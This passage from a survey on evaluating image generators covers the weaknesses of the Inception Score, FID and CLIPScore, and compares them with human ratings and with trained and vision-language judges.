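The formula doesn't use real images, so it can't penalise a generator for differing from them. Barratt and Sharma illustrate this with single numbers instead of pictures. Half the real data come from a bell curve centred at −1 and half from one centred at 1. The curves overlap, so even the best possible classifier can't reliably tell which curve numbers near zero came from. A generator that produces only enormous positive and negative numbers gets the maximum score of 2, while the real data score less.

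Borji notes that the score, like human inspection, can reward a program that merely returns its training images. Barratt and Sharma recommend reporting a test for memorisation alongside the score.

### Dependence on ImageNet's classes

Salimans and colleagues introduced the score with CIFAR-10, whose ten classes differ from the 1,000 ImageNet classes that Inception predicts. Barratt and Sharma found that the ten classes Inception predicts most often for real CIFAR-10 photographs include moving van, fox squirrel, Japanese spaniel and milk can. Moving van and Japanese spaniel are reasonable substitutes for CIFAR-10's truck and dog, but CIFAR-10 has no milk cans. ImageNet also splits cats into several breeds, so Inception may spread its probabilities across them even when a picture clearly shows a cat.

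As a result, real CIFAR-10 photographs count as rather unclear under the score. Barratt and Sharma's entropies correspond to about 25 effective classes for a typical CIFAR-10 photograph, compared with 4 for an ImageNet photograph and 91 for random pixels.

Scenes with several objects cause similar problems. Hinz and colleagues show COCO photographs for which the classifier's output had no clear top class, possibly because the objects were numerous or off-centre. They also found that the classifier put quite different scenes in the same class, which lowers the measured variety.

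The Inception Score is a poor fit for faces because ImageNet has no class for them. *Learning to Avoid Errors in GANs by Manipulating Input Spaces* (2017) applied the score to a GAN trained on celebrity photographs. The real photographs scored 3.29, while a set of faces, most of them severely broken, scored 2.58. Models that had collapsed scored nearly as high as models that worked well.

The score even depends on which version of the Inception classifier is used. Barratt and Sharma scored the same CIFAR-10 photographs with three versions that classify ImageNet photographs about equally well, with accuracies between 75.6% and 77.7%. The scores were 9.7, 10.9 and 11.2. The highest is 15% above the lowest, and a difference of that size between two generators could easily be mistaken for progress.

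### Repetition within a class

A generator that produces the same image every time scores 1, so the score detects complete collapse, but it can't detect repetition within a class. In the first row of the worked example, the two cats could be the same picture and the score would still be 1.44. With ImageNet's classes, a generator that stored one clear picture per class and repeated each 50 times could score close to 1,000.

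Borji reports that some researchers consider the score unreliable for detecting collapse, while one experiment found that collapsed generators usually got low scores. Both can be right, because the numerator falls if a generator loses whole classes, but the score may not change if the generator keeps every class and loses variety within them. FID, which compares generated images with real ones, is sensitive to lost variety within classes.

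### Images made to score 900

Salimans and colleagues recommended the score only as a "rough guide" for evaluating models trained in some other way. They warned that training a generator to maximise it would produce adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier give a confident wrong answer.

Barratt and Sharma showed that images can be altered specifically to raise the Inception Score. They took an image and a target class, calculated how to change each pixel to make the classifier more confident in that class, and adjusted every pixel slightly in that direction. After 100 such steps, they moved on to the next image and class, until they had covered all 1,000 classes. This makes the classifier nearly certain about each image and spreads the images equally across the classes, both of which raise the score.

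They reached a score of 986 starting from random noise and 900 starting from the output of a GAN trained on CIFAR-10. Real CIFAR-10 photographs score about 10. They write that the altered GAN images looked no more natural than the originals. *Score-Guided Generative Adversarial Networks* (Lee and Seok, 2020) describes the images that scored 900 as noise, but this better fits the set that started from noise.

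Few researchers would alter images this way on purpose, but they can optimise the score indirectly. Barratt and Sharma mention papers that use it to choose a network design, adjust settings or decide when to stop training. If a team tries a hundred versions and keeps the one with the highest score, it may partly be selecting for features that affect only the classifier.

Lee and Seok tried to train on the score without this problem. They calculated it with a different classifier, MobileNet, and used it only to supplement normal GAN training. They also capped the reward at the score of real images, so the generator gained nothing by exceeding it. Their CIFAR-10 images then scored 10.36 with the original Inception network, within the range of scores for real photographs. The gain therefore carried over to another classifier, though MobileNet was also trained on ImageNet and may share some of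 Inception's weaknesses.

As a stress test, Yang and colleagues optimised a modern generator for Inception-based scores, using training steps 100 times their usual size. It reached an Inception Score of 660, nearly three times that of real photographs, but its images had unnatural colours and obvious flaws. Their FID was 2.09, better than many respectable generators achieve, so reporting FID alongside the Inception Score would not have exposed the problem.

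### Use in 2025 and 2026

Papers on generators that produce an image for a given ImageNet class still commonly report the score, usually next to FID. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) reports 282.0, and *Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?* (2026) combines the score with FID and separate measures of fidelity and coverage. *Condition Errors Refinement in Autoregressive Image Generation with Diffusion Loss* (2026) lists having the highest Inception Score as one of its results. Photographs score 232.2 in the calculation by Yang and colleagues, so a higher score in this range is not good evidence of greater realism.

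*Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) compares ways of steering the same generator towards the requested class. It does not treat score differences between generators as evidence, because it scored them with different versions of the Inception software.

Researchers often use other scores for text-to-image models. *Opening the Black Box of Classifier-Free Guidance via Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports the Inception Score for its ImageNet experiments, but uses FID, CLIPScore and two scores for preference and aesthetics for images generated from prompts. This makes sense because a prompt may ask for something with no ImageNet class, and an image can show a clear object that the prompt didn't ask for.

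Some papers use the score well outside its original setting and note its limitations. *Benchmarking Vanilla GAN, DCGAN, and WGAN Architectures for MRI Reconstruction* (2026) applies it to magnetic resonance scans of the brain and body, but acknowledges that it was not designed for greyscale medical images. *AEGIS* (2026), a collection of generated academic images, warns that the score may be less sensitive for generators other than GANs.

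Other researchers have kept the formula and replaced the classifier. *Towards Better Alignment* (2025) trains a text-to-image model with rewards and uses the score to check that its images remain diverse. Because the model's training data go far beyond ImageNet, the paper replaces Inception with the part of CLIP that turns an image into a list of numbers. *iADD* (2026) follows a similar procedure, converting the list directly into probabilities. But the positions in the list are not classes, so a high probability at one of them doesn't mean that the network has recognised an object. The resulting score may still reflect variety, but the 2016 test with raters doesn't support using it to measure quality.

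Recent papers also continue to repeat the original claim. The survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025) describes the score as agreeing well with human evaluation. *Nested Annealed Training Scheme for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025) says that the score generally correlates well with human judgments of quality but can miss a collapse.

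## FID, CLIPScore and trained judges compared with people

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), introduced in 2017, is the most common automatic score for image generators. Unlike the Inception Score, it compares generated images with real ones. Papers on text-to-image models often report it with CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt.

### How FID and CLIPScore work

FID uses the Inception classifier but stops one step before the class probabilities. At that point, the network has turned the image into 2,048 numbers, called features. The calculation takes the features of many real and many generated images, often 50,000 of each. For each set, it finds the average of every feature (μ) and a covariance matrix (Σ), which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. With r for real and g for generated,

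FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr[Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½]

Tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The formula gives the distance between two bell-shaped distributions with these averages and covariances. With a single feature, it reduces to

FID = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

Suppose a feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in real photographs. In generator A's images it has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, and in generator B's it has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. Both generators have an FID of 1, although A's mean is slightly too high and B's images vary only half as much as the photographs.

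CLIPScore relies on CLIP, a pair of networks trained on pictures with captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers and the other does the same for a text, so that lists from a matching picture and caption point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, with negative values set to zero and the result multiplied by 2.5:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(image, text), 0)

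CLIPScore was designed to check captions of photographs, and it scores one image at a time. It doesn't measure variety, and it measures realism at most indirectly.

### HYPE's six face models

Zhou and colleagues compared HYPE's human error rates with FID for their six face models and found a rank correlation of −0.029. Perfect agreement would have given −1, because better generators should have higher error rates and lower FIDs. The table also includes KID (Kernel Inception Distance), which compares the same Inception features with a different formula.

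| Faces | Model | Human error rate | FID | KID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | StyleGAN, truncated | 50.7% | 131.7 | 0.005 |
| CelebA | ProGAN | 40.3% | 2.5 | 0.001 |
| FFHQ | StyleGAN, truncated | 27.6% | 13.8 | 0.007 |
| FFHQ | StyleGAN, not truncated | 19.0% | 4.4 | 0.001 |
| CelebA | BEGAN | 10.0% | 67.7 | 0.056 |
| CelebA | WGAN-GP | 3.8% | 43.6 | 0.046 |

The near-zero correlation depends on the first row. Without it, the correlation is −0.8. The FID of 131.7 is also suspicious, since this model's KID is slightly better than that of the truncated FFHQ model, which has an FID of 13.8. The decimal point may be misplaced. With an FID of 13.17, the correlation would be −0.66, close to the paper's reported −0.61 for KID.

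Pooling the two collections of faces causes another problem. FID measures the distance to a particular set of real images, so an FID for small celebrity faces and one for large FFHQ faces aren't on the same scale. The paper's ImageNet experiment shows how much this can matter. Across three generators (SN-GAN, and BigGAN with and without truncation) and five classes, the correlation over all 15 results was only −0.28. But when pairs of generators were compared within each class, FID and human error rates gave the same order in 11 of 15 comparisons. Three of the four mismatches were in the baseball player and library classes, and no generator fooled people on more than 3% of the baseball images.

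HYPE's text reports a correlation of +0.6 for FID on CIFAR-10, which would mean that worse FID scores went with more convincing images, but its table gives −0.8. The text's figures for FID and precision, another automatic score, seem to be swapped. HYPE is therefore much weaker evidence against FID than the often-quoted correlation of −0.03 suggests.

### Four text-to-image models

Otani and colleagues calculated both automatic scores for the images that their workers had rated.

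| Source | Fidelity | FID | Alignment | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 3.09 | 32.19 | 4.35 | 0.78 |
| GLIDE | 2.56 | 39.80 | 2.96 | 0.68 |
| CogView2 | 2.19 | 29.57 | 3.55 | 0.68 |
| LAFITE | 1.77 | 34.46 | 3.73 | 0.82 |
| Real photographs | 4.49 | – | 4.78 | 0.76 |

People ranked the models for fidelity in the order shown. FID ranks them second, fourth, first and third. The differences in rank are 1, 2, 2 and 1, whose squares add up to 10, so the rank correlation for four models is

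1 − (6 × 10) ÷ (4 × (4² − 1)) = 0

CogView2 had the best FID, although its images contained more visible artefacts than Stable Diffusion's. Otani and colleagues conclude that FID misses such irregular textures.

CLIPScore did better on the models, with a rank correlation of 0.74 with human alignment ratings. The correlation falls to 0.56 when the real photographs are included, because LAFITE and Stable Diffusion both get higher CLIPScores than the photographs, while human raters gave the photographs the highest alignment ratings.

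LAFITE scored well because its training rewarded images whose CLIP features were close to the text's, which is very similar to what CLIPScore measures. Stable Diffusion had no such reward. Otani and colleagues suggest that even a photograph and its true caption don't match perfectly in CLIP's feature space, and that Stable Diffusion's images already fall within that gap. It may also contribute that a caption mentions only some of what a photograph shows, whereas a generated image starts from the caption and may contain little else. A person doesn't mind an unmentioned parked car in the background, but the car may move the photograph's CLIP features away from the caption's.

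CLIPScore therefore can't show how far a good generator's images still are from real photographs. Other automatic scores may share this weakness. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *D-Judge*, compared images from nine generators with COCO photographs and found larger differences in human ratings than in automatic measurements.

### Diffusion models and the Inception network

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) is the largest of these comparisons, with 41 generators, more than 1,000 paid participants and 207,000 responses. It used a modified version of HYPE's untimed test on four collections of photographs (CIFAR-10, ImageNet, FFHQ faces and bedrooms), with 8 to 13 generators for each. It compared generators only within a collection, which avoids the pooling problem in HYPE.

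Diffusion models had the highest human error rates on every dataset except FFHQ, where they did about as well as GANs. But GANs often had better FIDs. Human error rates did not correlate strongly with any common metric based on Inception features, except on CIFAR-10.

To find out why, they mapped which parts of an image most affected the distance. For faces, the important regions were usually outside the face. For bedrooms, they were concentrated on a single object. This makes sense because Inception was trained to name the main object in a photograph, which doesn't require learning what makes skin look real.

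The researchers then kept the formula and changed the network. DINOv2 learned from a large, varied collection of images without class labels, and its maps covered both the main objects and the overall structure of the picture. With DINOv2 features, the Fréchet distance correlated with human error rates and no longer favoured GANs, so the formula was not the main cause of the mismatch. However, SwAV, a newer network that earlier work had proposed as a replacement, did relatively poorly. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) notes that features from SimCLRv2, also trained without labels, show almost no correlation with human judgment.

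### Does FID need to agree with ratings of single images?

FID also measures diversity, which a person can't see by looking at one picture. If FID and human ratings disagree, the reason could therefore be that the generated images lack variety.

HYPE, for example, tested StyleGAN with truncation, which produces more typical faces and fewer failures. On FFHQ, truncation raised the human error rate but worsened FID. Individual faces looked more real, but FID may have worsened because the set as a whole was further from the variety of real faces. Stein and colleagues found the same pattern in a diffusion model called DiT. When they steered it more strongly towards the requested class, people found its images more realistic, but the images became more alike and FID rose from 2.80 to 17.24.

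Diversity can therefore explain why one generator gets conflicting results at two settings, but not why FID ranked diffusion models below GANs. Stein and colleagues measured variety within each ImageNet class with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set effectively contains. GigaGAN, a large GAN, was much further from the variety of the real photographs than most of the diffusion models were, yet it had a better FID than most of them. If FID had been penalising diffusion models for lack of variety, it should have penalised GigaGAN more.

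The researchers also checked whether people mistake unusual images for fake ones, which would put a generator with varied output at a disadvantage. About 13 people judged each real photograph, and they did not call unusual photographs fake more often than ordinary ones.

One weakness of this reply is that the diversity comparison used DINOv2, the network the paper recommends. A network less sensitive to differences between GigaGAN's images could have given a different result. Human ratings of diversity, such as those collected by Albuquerque and colleagues, would be an independent check.

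### What noisy ratings do to a correlation

A metric can also look worse than it is because the ratings are unreliable. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between images, with the rest due to chance and differences between raters. If the errors in the ratings and in the metric are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of metric)

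An automatic score that always gives the same image the same value has a reliability of 1. If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.9 appears as 0.9 × √0.6, or 0.70, and a perfect metric would reach only √0.6, or 0.77.

Averaging more ratings per image raises the ceiling. If a single rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

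Krippendorff's alpha roughly estimates r, the reliability of a single rating. Otani and colleagues had an alpha of 0.41 for fidelity and collected three ratings per image. The average of three ratings would then have a reliability of 0.68, which limits a metric's image-by-image correlation with those averages to about 0.82. With 12 ratings per image, the limit would be about 0.94.

This can't explain FID's correlation of zero in their comparison of models, because each model's fidelity score was an average of 3,000 ratings and so was already highly reliable. But a correlation over four models is uncertain. Four models have 24 possible orders, and only a perfect match would happen by luck less than 5% of the time. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.83 to meet the same 5% threshold. The correlation of zero is therefore weak evidence of how FID would do on other models,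 although the people in the study clearly preferred GLIDE's fidelity to CogView2's.

A metric can rank models reliably even if it scores single images poorly. If its correlation with people's scores for single images is only 0.3, then given two random images, it would give the higher score to the one people rated higher about 60% of the time. Suppose two models differ in fidelity by 0.39 standard deviations, as GLIDE and CogView2 did. If the metric responds to that difference as it does to differences between images, the models' average scores will differ by about 0.12 standard deviations. With 1,000 images per model, chance typically shifts the difference by 0.045, so the metric would rank the models correctly more than 99% of the time.

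If a metric is biased toward one kind of model, such as GANs, averaging over more images will not remove the bias, but it will make the ranking look more certain.

### FID since 2023

Researchers now often report a version of FID that uses DINOv2 features alongside the original. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) reports both this version and CMMD, which compares CLIP features without assuming they are normally distributed. It notes that one of its generators works in a feature space built on DINOv2, so CMMD is the more independent check for that generator. There was a similar overlap between LAFITE and CLIPScore.

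Changing the network doesn't fix the limits of the formula itself. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) shows two sets of points that form clearly different pentagons but have the same average and covariance, so their Fréchet distance is 0. The paper also reports FID for real ImageNet photographs, using samples from the training set in place of generated images. FID was 4.13 with 10,000 photographs and 0.85 with 50,000. The photographs were equally real in both cases, so FIDs based on different numbers of images aren't comparable.

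Even the method used to shrink the photographs affects FID. Stein and colleagues calculated an FID of 5.30 for a version of StyleGAN2 whose developers had calculated 4.30, and traced the whole difference to the choice of resizing filter.

FID can also get worse as individual images get better. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with COCO photographs as the reference. When the generator took more denoising steps, FID rose, but so did scores from ImageReward, an automatic judge trained on human preferences. Lee and Kim split FID into contributions from different directions in the feature space and found that a single direction, from cluttered scenes to pictures of one simple subject, accounted for about two thirds of the rise.

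The generated pictures had drifted towards simpler compositions than those in the COCO reference photographs. A person judging whether a picture looks real has no reason to mark it down for showing one dog instead of a crowded kitchen. Composition also dominated the distance computed with DINOv2 features, so that distance can agree with human judgments across many generators and still mislead a researcher adjusting a single generator.

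### Judges trained on ratings

Researchers can train a model to predict people's answers rather than rely on a general-purpose network to match them. Kolchinski and colleagues tried this in 2019 with HYPE labels for 4,803 faces from ProGAN and StyleGAN. For each face, they measured how close its features were to those of real faces at seven layers of the Inception network. A simple statistical model then used the seven distances to predict whether a person would call the face real.

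The predictions matched 58.8% to 66.4% of the human labels, about as often as people agreed with one another (65.5% of labels for ProGAN and 58.9% for StyleGAN). But people called StyleGAN's faces real 62% of the time, so a program that always answered "real" would have come within about four points of the best result. The 65.0% accuracy on ProGAN's faces is more impressive because those labels were almost evenly split.

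The researchers also collected five votes on each of 400 further faces. The judge's scores had a rank correlation with the average vote of about 0.45 for ProGAN and 0.31 for StyleGAN. Much of the gap between the two models may come from noise in the votes. If chance-corrected agreement between people is taken as the reliability of one vote, the average of five votes has a reliability of about 0.69 for ProGAN and 0.42 for StyleGAN. Correcting for this with the formula above raises the correlations to roughly 0.55 and 0.48.

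Later judges learned from far more data, mostly paired comparisons. Such a judge gives each image a score s, and training adjusts the network to make people's choices as probable as possible, typically with

P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(s_j − s_i))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a strength of e^s for each image. Unlike an ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking, the network can also score images that nobody has compared.

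According to *HPSv3++* (2026), PickScore and the first two versions of HPS are modified CLIP models, and ImageReward is based on BLIP, a similar network. *HPSv3* (2025) instead uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and can answer questions about them. Its training data include 1.17 million pairs, with 9 to 19 annotators per item. HPSv3++ correctly predicts 86.7% of the preferences in that collection.

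An accuracy like this depends on how hard the pairs are to judge. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) tested judges on groups of three images with a known order of preference. The table gives accuracy on all three pairs in each group and on just the pair without the best image.

| Judge | All pairs | Pair without the best image |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.3% | 64.3% |
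| ImageReward | 63.8% | 64.6% |
| HPSv2 | 72.9% | 67.0% |
| PickScore | 79.0% | 74.8% |
| ICT-HP | 88.8% | 66.4% |

ICT-HP, the paper's own judge, has the best overall result because it always recognised the best image. On the remaining pair, it did only slightly better than plain CLIP and worse than PickScore. The second column is more useful than the first to a researcher comparing two mediocre images.

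### Vision-language models as judges

A general vision-language model can also judge images without training on ratings. The researcher gives it the prompt, the image and a question, much as they would a crowd worker. *MJ-BENCH* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested an early generation of these models on pairs in which one image had a verifiable flaw. GPT-4o was the best on average, but the openly available models were worse than small CLIP-based judges at recognising mismatches with the prompt and poor image quality. The models' answers were more accurate and stable on a scale with worded labels than on a numerical one.

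Including ties changes the results here, as it does with human raters. CLIP judged 38.1% of the alignment pairs correctly when ties were counted and 59.5% when they were left out.

Recent results vary widely with the task. In *GenArena* (2026), the best of several sizes of Qwen3-VL matched people's choices in 68.0% of pairs. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a model judge's rank correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.57 to 0.70, close to the correlations between people. The judge agreed less with people on visible defects, because it was too lenient about unreadable text and glitches at the edges of objects, which people consistently noticed.

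Narrow questions tend to produce better agreement. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) tested whether generators place objects in the order the prompt mentions them. Experts gave each of 2,400 results one of three labels. Cohen's kappa between the experts and four candidate judges ranged from 0.47 to 0.81, so the choice of judge mattered a great deal even for a question this narrow.

*Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) compares automatic judgments with human ones on a broad question and a narrow one. The broad question was which of two images expressed a value more strongly. Human annotators agreed with each other on this with a kappa of 0.30. Three vision-language models agreed with each other more, at 0.55, but the best one reached only 0.30 with the human majority, and the other two reached 0.12 to 0.14. The models and people disagreed mainly over ties. The human majority called the images about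 the same in 30 of 60 pairs, while the majority of models did so in only 5. On the narrow question of whether an image expressed the value at all, an automatic score reached a kappa of 0.65 with people.

Agreement among automatic judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right, since models trained on similar data can share an error.

The correlations are higher for ranking whole generators. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), a judge trained on more than 130,000 expert-annotated images ranked generators on creative tasks much as senior experts did, with correlations of 0.92 for Chinese prompts and 0.90 for English ones. Zhaoqianqian and colleagues report 0.983 for nine generators of text-heavy images, using a text-recognition tool together with a vision-language model that works through a fixed checklist. This means the two rankings differed only in the order of one adjacent pair. Rankings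 from other benchmarks correlated at 0.54 to 0.73 with the same human ratings, but the comparison favours the new benchmark because the raters scored images made from its prompts on its four criteria. The nine generators also ranged from almost unusable to nearly perfect at this task, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

### What a judge takes from its training data

A trained judge's scores reflect the design of the study that collected its ratings, including choices that the judge's users may never see. The first of these choices is the question raters were asked. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, which came from a website where people typed their own prompts and marked which image they preferred or declared a tie, according to *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026). PickScore's single number therefore mixes alignment, realism and aesthetic appeal in whatever proportions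 those people weighed them. HPSv3++ partly avoids this with 95,000 pairs judged on how well the images follow the text and 117,000 judged on aesthetics.

The pairwise format also limits what a score can mean. When all the training pairs compare images from the same prompt, adding 10 points to every image of a castle would leave the predicted choices unchanged, so a castle that scores 22 isn't necessarily better than a dog that scores 20. Averages over the same prompts can still be compared between generators, because any such bonus cancels out. Like win rates, the scores don't show whether the better image is any good. Wiles and colleagues found that the rating template changes which metric looks best. This applies to these judges too, since one trained on pairs has an advantage when the test also consists of pairs.

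The judge also learns the tastes of particular raters. Pick-a-Pic records the preferences of people who chose to use an image generator, while the Qwen judge learned from 80 annotators from art academies. A company can't assume that a judge trained on either group's ratings will predict what its customers like. If raters disagree, a judge that outputs one score per image will favour the majority's taste and hide the minority's. A habit that many raters share, such as choosing the more saturated picture, also becomes part of the score.

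When vision-language models are used without such training, the researcher chooses the question and answer options and can easily change them. The models' criteria for a good image come from training data that the researcher usually can't inspect.

Human ratings also cover only the images that raters were shown. A judge trained on the obvious failures of 2022 may not distinguish well between two nearly flawless pictures from 2026, and HPSv3++ was designed partly to deal with this change. It is also meant to handle the shift that occurs when developers use a judge's score as a reward for training a generator, which then produces high-scoring images, including kinds that the original raters never saw.

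Choosing images with a judge can cause a similar problem without any training. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) used a vision-language model to pick the best of several generated images, then checked the results against human judgments. Vision-language judges from two model families scored the chosen images too highly. If one such model selects the images and another scores them, errors that both miss will count as improvements. The final comparison therefore needs human raters or a judge that works differently.
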